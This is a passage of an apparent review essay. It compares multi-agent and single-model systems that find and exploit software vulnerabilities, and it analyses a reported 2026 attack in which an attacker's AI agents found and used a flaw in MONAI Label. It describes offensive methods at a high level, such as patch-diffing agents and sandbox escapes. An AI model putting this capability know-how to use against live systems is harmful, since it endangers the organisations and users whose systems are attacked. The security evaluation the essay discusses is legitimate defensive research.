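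Steven Yu, one of the researchers, puts the cost at about $20 per flaw. He warns that this "doesn't mean you can easily find a vulnerability in any WordPress site" for that money. There are more than a million plug-ins, many written by volunteers with no security budget, and the researchers could collect flaws from any that had weak code. Someone trying to break into a particular site has to find a flaw in the software that site runs. Yu also doesn't expect the cost to be the same for other kinds of software.

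The $20 covers only the model. Yu's team checked every finding by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes per flaw. For 300 flaws, that is 150 to 300 hours, two to four times as long as the scan. Zhu and colleagues assumed that a human expert costs $50 an hour. At that rate, checking a flaw costs $25 to $50, which is more than finding it costs.

False positives raise the cost further. If m is the model cost per real flaw, h the hours needed to check one report, w the hourly wage and p the share of checked reports that are real, and if false reports take as long to check as real ones, then

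cost per confirmed flaw = m + (h × w) / p

If the model costs $20 per real flaw (m) and a person paid $50 an hour (w) takes 45 minutes to check each report (h), a confirmed flaw costs about $58 when every report is real and $95 when only half are. A cheaper model lowers only m. When checking makes up most of the cost, adding a stage that filters out false reports can save more money than improving the search.

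In the WordPress system, the browser test removed more than 80 percent of the false positives. A single agent could also test its own exploits in a browser. Help Net Security reports no comparison with a single agent, so it is unclear how much dividing the work into tasks helped find the 300 flaws.

People still have to check some results of automatic tests. During CyberGym's main experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed programs already patched against the flaw being tested. Wang and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. Manual analysis reduced these to nine new flaws, because several inputs can trigger the same one. With WordPress plug-ins, a person sometimes also has to decide whether a suspicious feature is a flaw or intentional.

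Yu calls human review the main bottleneck. He says NIST and ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers, have massive backlogs. He expects more programmes to accept reports only from invited members. Others use AI for the checking as well. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress, describes a tool called Eclipse in *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026). Eclipse sorts reports from outside researchers and from the company's own automated search. Wordfence says the tool has greatly sped up its warnings to plug-in makers.

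### Co-RedTeam, an academic test

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of work on published benchmarks. The paper, by researchers from Google and Michigan State University, appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

An orchestrator runs the system in two stages. In the discovery stage, an analysis agent reads the code and consults general documents on types of flaw. For each suspected flaw, it must show where untrusted input enters the program, where that input does harm and why the existing checks may not stop it. A critique agent then approves the claim, rejects it or sends it back for better evidence.

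In the exploitation stage, a planner writes a series of steps and marks each one as planned, done or blocked. A validation agent checks the next command before an execution agent runs it in an isolated copy of the program. An evaluation agent then interprets the result. The planner uses this to revise the remaining steps, something David and Gervais's planner could not do. Co-RedTeam also keeps a memory of patterns and techniques from earlier tasks.

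He and colleagues report success rates above 60 percent for exploiting flaws and about 20 percent for detecting them. They tested on CyberGym, Cybench's capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench's set of 40 flaws in real projects. Detection was the weaker part, though the size of the gap means little because the two rates come from different tasks. The orchestrator skips the discovery stage when it receives an adequate description of the flaw, so a level 1 CyberGym task, which includes a description of the flaw, would test mainly the exploitation stage.

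The team's detection rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of rival systems, and the team did better with several different models. He and colleagues also note that existing single-agent systems often succeed on fewer than 10 percent of tasks in large codebases. But they say those systems also make less use of execution results and do not learn from earlier attempts, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from having several agents.

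In their ablations, execution feedback, structured interaction between the agents and memory all mattered. Only the finding about interaction bears directly on dividing work among agents, because a single agent could also run its exploits and keep notes. The benefit from memory is a little surprising, because lessons shared across tasks did not help in Fan and colleagues' zero-day tests. Memory of past exploits may be more useful once an agent knows which flaw it is working on.

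Papers on other academic systems report only large counts. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026), for instance, credits its system VulnSage with 146 verified new flaws. Without a single-agent run on the same code, this count, like Microsoft's 16, can't show whether using several agents helped.

### Letting a program design the team

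Engineers chose the roles in all the systems above. Liu and colleagues instead built AgentFlow, which searches for a good team automatically. *Automated Harness Synthesis* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that AgentFlow represents a team as a graph that specifies each agent's role, prompt and tools, and which agents receive its results. AgentFlow proposes a team, runs it, scores it and uses the failures to propose a better one.

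It learns about the failures from test results, the program's output, automatic reports of memory errors and a record of which lines of the target ran. The record of executed lines shows which parts of the program no agent has reached, so it could help with the incomplete exploration that held back HPTSA.

AgentFlow produced a team of AI agents that found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome, a program with more than 35 million lines of code. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

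AgentFlow's benchmark score comes from TerminalBench-2, a set of general command-line tasks mostly unrelated to finding flaws. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists AgentFlow at 84.3 percent, running on a Claude Opus 4 model. Terminus 2, a plain scaffold with one agent and one terminal, scored 65.6 percent on a model from the same series. The gap suggests that a scaffold can matter a great deal even with a strong model. It is weaker evidence that teams help, because ForgeCode, a scaffold for writing software, came within three points of AgentFlow. Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) lists three problems with single agents: their context windows overfill, they forget findings, and they are slow because they do everything in sequence. All three are plausible in a program as large as Chrome, but a score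 on general tasks does not measure how much they matter there.

This kind of search can also fit the team too closely to the tests used during the search. *MetaVul* (2026), a later system that searches for flaw-detection scaffolds, guards against this by hiding the final test from its agents until the search is over. It then tries the best designs on new code and on models not used in the search.

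### Forty-five agents with a shared forum

One practical reason to divide the work is that no context window can hold a codebase as large as Windows or Chrome. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, says its search for flaws needs hundreds of separate investigations that persist from one run to the next. An orchestrating program has to keep track of them and remove duplicates, but the agents carrying them out don't need to communicate with one another.

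In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether communication helps agents find flaws. The company gave 45 agents the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post to a shared forum and review each other's findings. They had no planner and no assigned roles, but some built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents and assigned each one a section of the code to search.

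With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents were told to look in the core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. On its rounded figures, the communicating agents still used fewer, at about 200,000 per flaw, even if all 27 million tokens are divided by only the 133 or so flaws in the core directories. The independent agents found so few flaws, though, that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

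Much of the larger team's advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find. Independent agents could have that freedom too, but they might all search the same places. Anthropic saw agents make the same choice in another experiment, where 18 of 30 gave their branch of a shared project the same name. A forum lets agents see what the others are doing and search elsewhere.

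The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The 45 agents used four times as many tokens as the independent agents but missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Neither method came close to finding every flaw in the code, and someone who wanted to find as many as possible would have reason to use both.

In this comparison, a separate agent, rather than a person, decided whether each finding was new and valid, so both totals may include false positives. The communicating agents found 41 flaws with Claude Opus 4.8, less than a sixth of the number they found with Mythos Preview. Unless the Opus run was much shorter, changing the model made more difference than letting the agents communicate.

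## Strong single models with little structure around them

If the model matters more than communication between agents, better models might make dividing the work unnecessary. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found many previously unknown flaws in early 2026 without a planner or specialist agents.

### From 500 flaws to thousands

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, and that people had validated them. The model worked in a virtual machine with the source code, standard utilities and analysis tools such as debuggers, but no special instructions on how to use them. The researchers concentrated on memory errors because crashes and automatic memory checks make them easy to confirm. Claude sorted the crashes and removed duplicates before people looked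 at the rest.

One of the flaws was in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Opus 4.6 first fed the program random inputs and then analysed the code, but found nothing significant either way. It then read the history of changes to the code, found an earlier security fix and looked for other places that needed the same fix. Unlike the lone GPT-4 agent of 2024, it changed its approach without a manager. But Carlini and colleagues picked this example to show what the model does well, so we cannot infer from it how often a lone agent recovers this way.

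The same model spent two weeks searching Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. They found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Anthropic later described all 112 reports as true positives, but that seems to mean only that the bugs were real, since Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some had no bearing on security.

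Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting these flaws. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it produced two exploits, both of which worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox.

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. They say it can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Outside experts had by then reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 percent. This suggests that few of the 198 were false alarms. But Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, so the 198 are not a random sample of the thousands.

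Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document it will release later. The hash will prove that the document existed in April, but it can't show that the flaw is real.

One of the flaws that Anthropic could describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

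In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that takes complete control of a server, with no human help after the initial request. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had not exploited any flaw from a remote machine, but it had succeeded nearly a dozen times in combining flaws to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. For some of the browser attacks, the model wrote the initial exploits alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make them more severe.

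### The same tests with a newer model

Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox exploit test with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts. The researchers do not give the exact number of attempts. If the rerun used the same scaffold and a similar number of attempts, a difference this large must come mostly from the model. If it also used the original test environment, the 181 exploits would not have got past the sandbox in an ordinary copy of Firefox.

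Another test ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the most serious grade, full control over what the program does next, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did.

The newer model therefore improved more at exploiting flaws than at causing crashes. T-Agent's results suggested that a team helps mainly with the search, so the model made its largest gains in the part of the job where the team had helped least. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues called the model's exploit development a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, and said they were most worried by its ability to build complete attacks out of partial ones.

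### Many copies without a planner

These results came from many agents running the same model. In the Mythos Preview searches, Claude first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. The scaffold then starts many copies of the agent in parallel and prompts each to focus on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. Each copy runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a container that holds the program and all its source code.

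Each copy of the model reads the code, looks for a possible flaw and runs the program to test it. It then either reports the flaw and demonstrates it, or states that there is none. Another agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. Carlini and colleagues say they had used the same scaffold in their earlier searches, so they probably also ran many copies of Opus 4.6, although the February account mentions only the virtual machine.

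HPTSA divided the work among specialists in different attacks, and a manager used earlier results to choose which specialist to run next. In Anthropic's setup, each copy of the model does the whole job, from first suspicion to exploit, with the same tools and nearly the same instructions as the others. The copies do not learn from one another. The ranking happens once, before there are any results, and the agent that checks reports does not direct the search.

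This simple scaffold still provides two of the benefits expected of a team. Each copy starts with an empty context window, and because the copies are assigned different files, they don't all search the same place. Working down a list also avoids HPTSA's problem with pages its planner never saw, though the budget may run out before a copy reaches a flaw in a low-rated file. The arrangement resembles the independent agents that did best in the 600-run study, except that each copy starts in a different place.

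HPTSA's tests did not show whether a planner does better than a program that works through the target in a fixed order. Anthropic's scaffold is close to such a program, and with a strong model it found thousands of likely flaws. It is still unknown whether the same model would have found more with a planner at the same cost.

### OpenAI's Critical level

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies its models by how much harm they could do. It places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can find flaws and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-defended critical systems in real use, without human intervention. "Zero-day" here appears to mean a flaw that nobody has reported. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level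 goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack that combined several flaws. In separate expert-led testing, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI says it is reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, whose confirmation would make the claim easier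 to check.

According to the designation, Astra can do this "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The second phrase is looser than the definition's "without human intervention", because a person could still choose the target or step in occasionally. The designation also describes the model together with its tools, so it doesn't show how much structure the model needs.

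The security company Irregular tested Astra independently on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. On another of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. These results support OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, though Astra still fails against many real targets.

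### Forescout's four new flaws

The security company Forescout tested both single agents and a more structured system on the same software. In 2025 it had tested 50 models, of which 55 percent failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent failed to develop an exploit. In 2026 it tested eight newer models, and all of them found the flaws in two short pieces of code. Four wrote a working exploit for a simple program, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also exploited a harder one.

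Better models are only part of the explanation. Forescout chose the eight models partly because they or their predecessors had done well in tests, while the 50 included weak models sold on criminal forums. The scaffold also changed. In 2025 a researcher exchanged messages with each model and carried out its instructions, but in 2026 the models worked as agents with a command line.

That change did not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had exploited the harder program in 2025 with a researcher's help, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed when working alone. Forescout noticed that small command errors could lead an agent to abandon its plan, and suspects that a person would have prevented this. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks, so its failures are weak evidence about its ability.

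Forescout then gave the models a real target, an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout knew of several flaws in it and removed some of the easier ones. Each model had five runs, with instructions to report only critical flaws that would let an attacker run code. Five of the 40 runs succeeded, three of them by Opus 4.6. Another 28 ended in false positives, including all five by Kimi K2.5, which had passed every earlier task.

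In one run, Opus 4.6 found an unreported flaw in OpenNDS that Forescout's researchers had missed when they analysed the code by hand. The flaw is also in the latest version.

The researchers searched that latest version with RAPTOR, a set of Claude agents that runs conventional code scanners and filters their warnings. RAPTOR started with 72 warnings and discarded 66. Another Claude agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of the program and rejected four. The other two were new flaws. A custom workflow, with extra rules and refined prompts, found a fourth flaw.

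RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found on its own, because the more elaborate system restricted what the model looked at. RAPTOR's scanners could not follow data from the C code into the scripts that the program runs, so the agents received no warning.

The counts of one flaw for single prompts and three for structured systems cannot be compared fairly. The single agents searched an older version of the software, and their instructions excluded flaws that only crash or slow the program, such as one of the two that RAPTOR found. Forescout also did not match the costs of the two approaches. The results do show that the methods can find different flaws in the same software.

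### The case for the scaffold

Julien Lair of Quarkslab, a French security company, takes the opposite view in *From AI Agents to RCE* (2026): "The edge isn't the AI model, but how you assemble the system around it." His scaffold builds a map of the code that agents can query, and conventional software does part of the analysis. The agents then work in fixed stages, surveying the code, analysing it, checking suspected flaws, looking for ways to combine them and attempting an exploit.

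Quarkslab tried the scaffold on FreeRDP, a program for using a computer remotely. It found two flaws that an attacker could combine to run code on the user's machine. A researcher directed the investigation and checked every important step. This was deliberate, because Lair considers a researcher's attention the scarce resource. He points to curl, a widely used data transfer tool, where the share of submitted reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. Curl's reward programme for such reports eventually closed.

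Lair's argument is persuasive about how to save a researcher's time, but less persuasive about what finds flaws, because the model, the scaffold and the researcher all contributed to the FreeRDP result. Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit is also evidence against any general claim that the advantage does not come from the model, because Mythos Preview exploited that flaw without the human guidance that Opus 4.6 needed.

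Other results suggest that the system around the model matters. According to the threat-intelligence company Intel 471, the security firm Aisle claims that its system found all 12 previously unknown flaws disclosed in the January 2026 patch for OpenSSL, a heavily checked encryption library. The patch came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so finding such flaws did not require that model.

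SecWest's *From Discovery to Patch* presents a system that found "substantially more vulnerabilities" than Claude Code. This is closer to the comparison we need, because Anthropic's scaffold is also built on Claude Code. But the researchers attribute the improvement to better management of the context window, for instance by compressing the record of the model's reasoning, and a single agent could use the same techniques.

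*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) moves much of the search out of the model. Language models write search rules for each kind of flaw, and ordinary software applies the rules to new code. Agents then try to prove each suspected flaw with a working attack, which a separate program checks. The system detected 64 of 66 known flaws, a rate over 60 percentage points higher than those of the conventional and hybrid tools the researchers tested. On 50 widely used systems, it produced 510 such proofs. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and have received 12 CVE numbers so far. They could not run closed systems such as Anthropic's, so the results do not show whether Antiproof would beat a strong model with a simple scaffold.

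### A test that would separate the two effects

The Firefox rerun came close to changing only the model. Measuring the value of a team requires the opposite, with the same model and budget both with and without the team. Let S(m, team) be the number of different confirmed flaws that a team finds when it runs on model m, and S(m, copies) the number that independent copies of a single agent find for the same money. Then

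benefit of the team = S(m, team) − S(m, copies)

If better models make the team unnecessary, this difference should shrink towards zero as the model m improves. Testing this takes at least four sets of runs, because an older and a newer model must each be tested with and without the team.

A team should be compared with many copies of a lone agent, because a single attempt is too easy to beat. Both systems also need the same tools and the same way of checking exploits. Otherwise the team might win only because it has a better scanner, as T-Agent may have done in its first test.

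In the rerun of CVE-Bench, when the agents had no description of the flaw, T-Agent's lead over 16 attempts by the minimal agent was 15 percentage points with Kimi-K2.5, the highest-scoring model, and 2.5 to 7.5 points with the other three. The team helped the best of the four models most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if better models made teams unnecessary. This is only rough evidence, because the budgets were not equal and the four models did not include one like Mythos Preview.

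Testers should include known flaws among the targets so that they can count misses. They should also run each system many times, because one success may be luck. PentesterLab (2026) describes a tool called open·kritt whose developers measure how often a workflow finds a known flaw over many attempts. Searching current software as well would reduce the risk that the answers were in the model's training data.

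A thousand runs with a team, plus an equal budget for independent copies, would cost less than $40,000 per model at the price of the OpenBSD search. The reports would also need human reviewers, who should not know which system produced them.

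## The MONAI Label attack of 2026, a case outside the laboratory

On 20 November 2026, Amazon reported that an attacker's AI agents had found a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program and used it to take control of a university's server. The program appears to be MONAI Label, which research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The evidence comes from records that the attacker left exposed on the internet, rather than from a study designed to answer a research question.

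### An attacker's server with no password

On 10 September, Amazon's analysts found a server running Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Its operator had not set a password, so the analysts could read the operator's prompts and a history of the agents' actions, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. The history showed a campaign against universities in East Asia outside mainland China, which began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours.

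The operator gave the agents a list of addresses and the goal to "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine. CJ Moses, the security chief who published Amazon's report, says the agents then planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step".

Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose engine that searches for a path from a starting point to a goal. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, a company that investigated a different Cairn campaign, told Greig that the program has "no internal structuring for cybersecurity". HPTSA's agents, by contrast, had roles set in advance. Press accounts of Amazon's report mention several agents but don't describe any such roles or name the language model. The agents in the attack therefore worked together, but it isn't clear that a planner was directing specialists.

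### What the 11 minutes measure

Amazon describes attempts on three targets, two of which failed. One of the failed attempts was on a Redis database that accepted connections without a password. The agents worked on it for about 16 hours and took 148 actions. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that they tried several ways of turning access to the database into control of the machine, then moved on to neighbouring services. Unlike the lone GPT-4 agent of 2024, these agents kept changing their approach, but they only mapped the internal network and never got a shell.

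At another university, the agents collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, lab websites and research papers. They spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, and none worked.

The remaining target was running the medical-imaging program. The agents mapped its API, the set of requests it accepts from other software. They found that the program did not properly check where it saved uploaded files, and used this flaw to write their own files to the server. They went from mapping the API to writing files in about 11 minutes.

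That figure leaves out the earlier failures, the work of identifying the program, and the takeover of the server. The agents gained root access (full administrator control) only in a later session, when they used the same flaw to run their code on the server. Reed (2026) points out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that the trade publication Dark Reading wrongly reported in a headline that they gained root in 11 minutes.

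People chose the targets and the goal. The operator intervened in one session, giving the agents a tunnel into a second university's network, where the same program was running, and directing them to attack other machines there.

### What Amazon saw and what it inferred

The records show the operator's instructions, the failed attempts, the file-writing and the root access, but Amazon had to infer that the flaw was previously unknown. It has high confidence in this because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. Someone else could have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret, but the records show that the agents found it by testing the program.

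Amazon also infers that the attacker used the flaw to break into the second university and set up the tunnel. Greig reports this breach as fact, but The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) says Amazon has not confirmed it. Even if Amazon is right, a person may have carried out the second break-in, so it should not count as another success for the agents.

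Amazon attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to a "Chinese-nexus" actor, but names no group or government. It cites prompts in Simplified Chinese, timestamps that followed China Standard Time, and the targeting of universities likely to be of strategic interest to China. Reed notes that anyone can fake a language or a clock setting. He considers the choice of targets stronger evidence, although Amazon only inferred China's interest in them.

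Amazon does not name the program either. Reed identified it from a security advisory published on 18 November, in which MONAI Label's maintainers credit Amazon's disclosure account. Reed calls the match an inference, but several news outlets state it as fact. The match is very probably correct, because the catalogue entry for MONAI Label's flaw, CVE-2026-133968, also lists it as exploited since September.

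The maintainers have confirmed the flaw, but that does not show who found it or how. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave federal agencies until 26 November to fix it. This listing may not be independent confirmation of the attack, because it links only to the maintainers' advisory and fix and, according to Reed, does not identify whose attacks the agency counted. CISA's own assessment in the CVE record gives the exploitation status as "none".

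Amazon is the only source for what the agents did. The universities were not customers of Amazon's cloud business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), and Amazon reconstructed the attack from the attacker's server. It has declined to name the universities or their country, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened. Amazon did not report any theft of scans or patient data.

### An easy target

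MONAI Label runs without a login by default, so anyone who can reach the server can exploit the flaw. The program can write files only where the account running it has permission. On the university's server, the attackers' code ran as root, which suggests that the program had full administrator rights. The maintainers advise users to turn on the login, keep the server off untrusted networks and run it from an account with limited rights. The university apparently failed to take at least the last of these precautions.

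The flaw was also of a familiar kind, which Reed calls "a basic input-validation failure", meaning that the program accepted user input without checking it. It had been there since at least version 0.8.5, which dates from 2024, about two years before the attack. The agents could in principle have read the public source code, but the press accounts describe them only as probing the running program.

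The targets in this attack were far less well defended than those in OpenAI's Critical level. But a poorly protected server does not guarantee success, as the agents found with the Redis database.

### Google's May report

Six months earlier, on 11 May, Google had reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script to bypass two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

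Google's evidence for the use of AI was the style of the script. Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*, quotes Google's analysts, who pointed to many explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google does not believe that its own model, Gemini, was involved.

These clues are good evidence that a language model helped write the script but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. Rowe nevertheless writes that the hackers used AI "to uncover and exploit" the flaw. Amazon's evidence is stronger on this point because its analysts could see the agents testing the program before they exploited it.

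The published evidence also does not show that several agents worked on the May exploit. The same Google report describes a suspected Chinese group that used agent frameworks to probe a Japanese target, but Knowledge Hub Media's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find a Zero-Day Exploit* makes clear that this was a separate case.

### A system that works backwards from patches

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes the next major case, a system called exploit_agent that Google's analysts found on another exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, this was the first time Google had seen attackers fully automate both the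 discovery and the exploitation of flaws. The server also held data stolen from victims.

"Discovery" here means rediscovering flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed. A patch gives an attacker even more help than a CVE description. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that language models do especially well with patched flaws because they can focus on a few sources, such as code versions and release notes. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search.

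MONAI Label shows how a patch could help such a system find a flaw. The maintainers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October, but The Hacker News reported on 21 November that users still had no fixed version to install. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that the maintainers released one on 22 November. For nearly five weeks, anyone could have worked out the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while ordinary users remained exposed.

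Google's counts do not yet show AI causing a large, steady rise in zero-day attacks. Between January and August 2026, published vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled. Zero-day exploits rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. One month is too little to establish a trend, and the totals don't show how many attackers used AI.

Google also saw attackers using Cairn against the US aerospace sector. This independently confirms that attackers use the program, but doesn't show whether Amazon's account of the university attack is right.

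### One success and an unknown number of attempts

If Amazon's account is accurate, this one well-documented case is enough to show that AI agents can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a live system without a person choosing each step. It also answers the objection that agents succeed only because researchers chose flaws they knew to be exploitable. Nobody had prepared this target, and the operator apparently did not know about the flaw.

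A single case cannot establish how often such attacks succeed. Amazon describes one success against three targets, but the operator's list may have been longer. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the success rate would be about 6 to 79 percent. They probably are not, because companies have more reason to publicise an attack that worked.

An incident like this would be unsurprising even if agents almost never found an unknown flaw, because other attackers have made many attempts too. The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels, according to Help Net Security, and one group of attackers alone had run over 1,100 projects. If each of 1,100 unrelated projects had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, the chance of at least one success would be 67 percent.

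Success rates are available for other Cairn campaigns, but not for unknown flaws. In the group with over 1,100 projects, about one task in ten reached its goal, and those that did took just under 23 hours on average. Amazon's figure of 11 minutes looks exceptional by comparison, but it covers only part of a task, while NorForge's average covers whole tasks.

UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes* reports that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, counted 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations, and that the attackers compromised at least ten of those organisations. This rate is much higher than one in ten, but it is measured per organisation rather than per task. The attackers mostly exploited weak passwords, faulty login checks and old flaws from the CVE list.

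Amazon's case also cannot show that a team is better than a single agent, because nobody tried a single agent on the same server. The flaw was simple and the agents found it quickly, so one agent with the same model might have found it too. Help Net Security describes the agents as very persistent, but a single agent can also run for 16 hours if its operator pays for it.

Researchers could test this by running both against an isolated copy of version 0.8.5 on equal budgets. They would need a model whose training data ended before the fix became public in October 2026, and would have to block web access because the advisory now describes the flaw.

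## What the tests give the agent and what real targets do not

A test on an isolated copy of MONAI Label would still favour the agent. The tester would choose the program because it has a flaw, could restart it after every failure, and would not have anyone watching for intruders. The earlier benchmarks all gave their agents some of these advantages, and each can raise the score.

Three benchmarks withhold more information from the agent. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find, trigger and repair flaws in C and C++ projects. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linux kernel and parts of two browsers. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses real web applications and simulated company networks. The table compares these three with the earlier cases. "Free retries" means that a failed attempt neither ends the search nor alerts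 anyone.

| Case | Flaw certain to exist | Place or kind narrowed | Account or source code supplied | Success signalled automatically | Free retries | Defenders | Flaw new to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA's 14 flaws | Yes | Unclear, prompts unpublished | Account | No, judged by hand | Yes | No | No |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day setting | Yes | Eight goals listed | Account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
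| The 600-run study | Yes | No, but tiny programs | Source code in half the runs | Yes | Yes | No | Planted |
| CyberGym, level 1 | Yes | Yes, by a description | Source code | Yes, a crash | Yes | No | No |
| CyberGym-E2E | Yes | Memory errors only | Source code | Yes, a crash | Yes | No | No |
| SEC-bench Pro | Yes | Files and kind named | Source code | Yes, a crash | Yes | No | No |
| AgentCyberRange, least help | Yes | No | Neither | Checked afterwards | Yes | In some networks | 18 of 110 web flaws |
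| Microsoft's search of Windows | No | No | Source code | For some kinds of flaw | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview searches | No | No | Source code | Mainly for crashes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MONAI Label attack | No | No | Neither reported | Only the server's response | No, each risked detection | None reported | Yes |

Some of this help is realistic for open-source software, because an attacker can study their own copy, but not for a live server running private code.

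### Three benchmarks and the help they still give

CyberGym-E2E contains 920 past flaws from 139 projects, with a median of about 613,000 lines of code. The agent gets the old source code in a working build environment, but no description of the flaw. It has to produce an input that crashes the program, then write a patch that prevents the crash without breaking the project's own tests. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored highest, at 65.9 percent.

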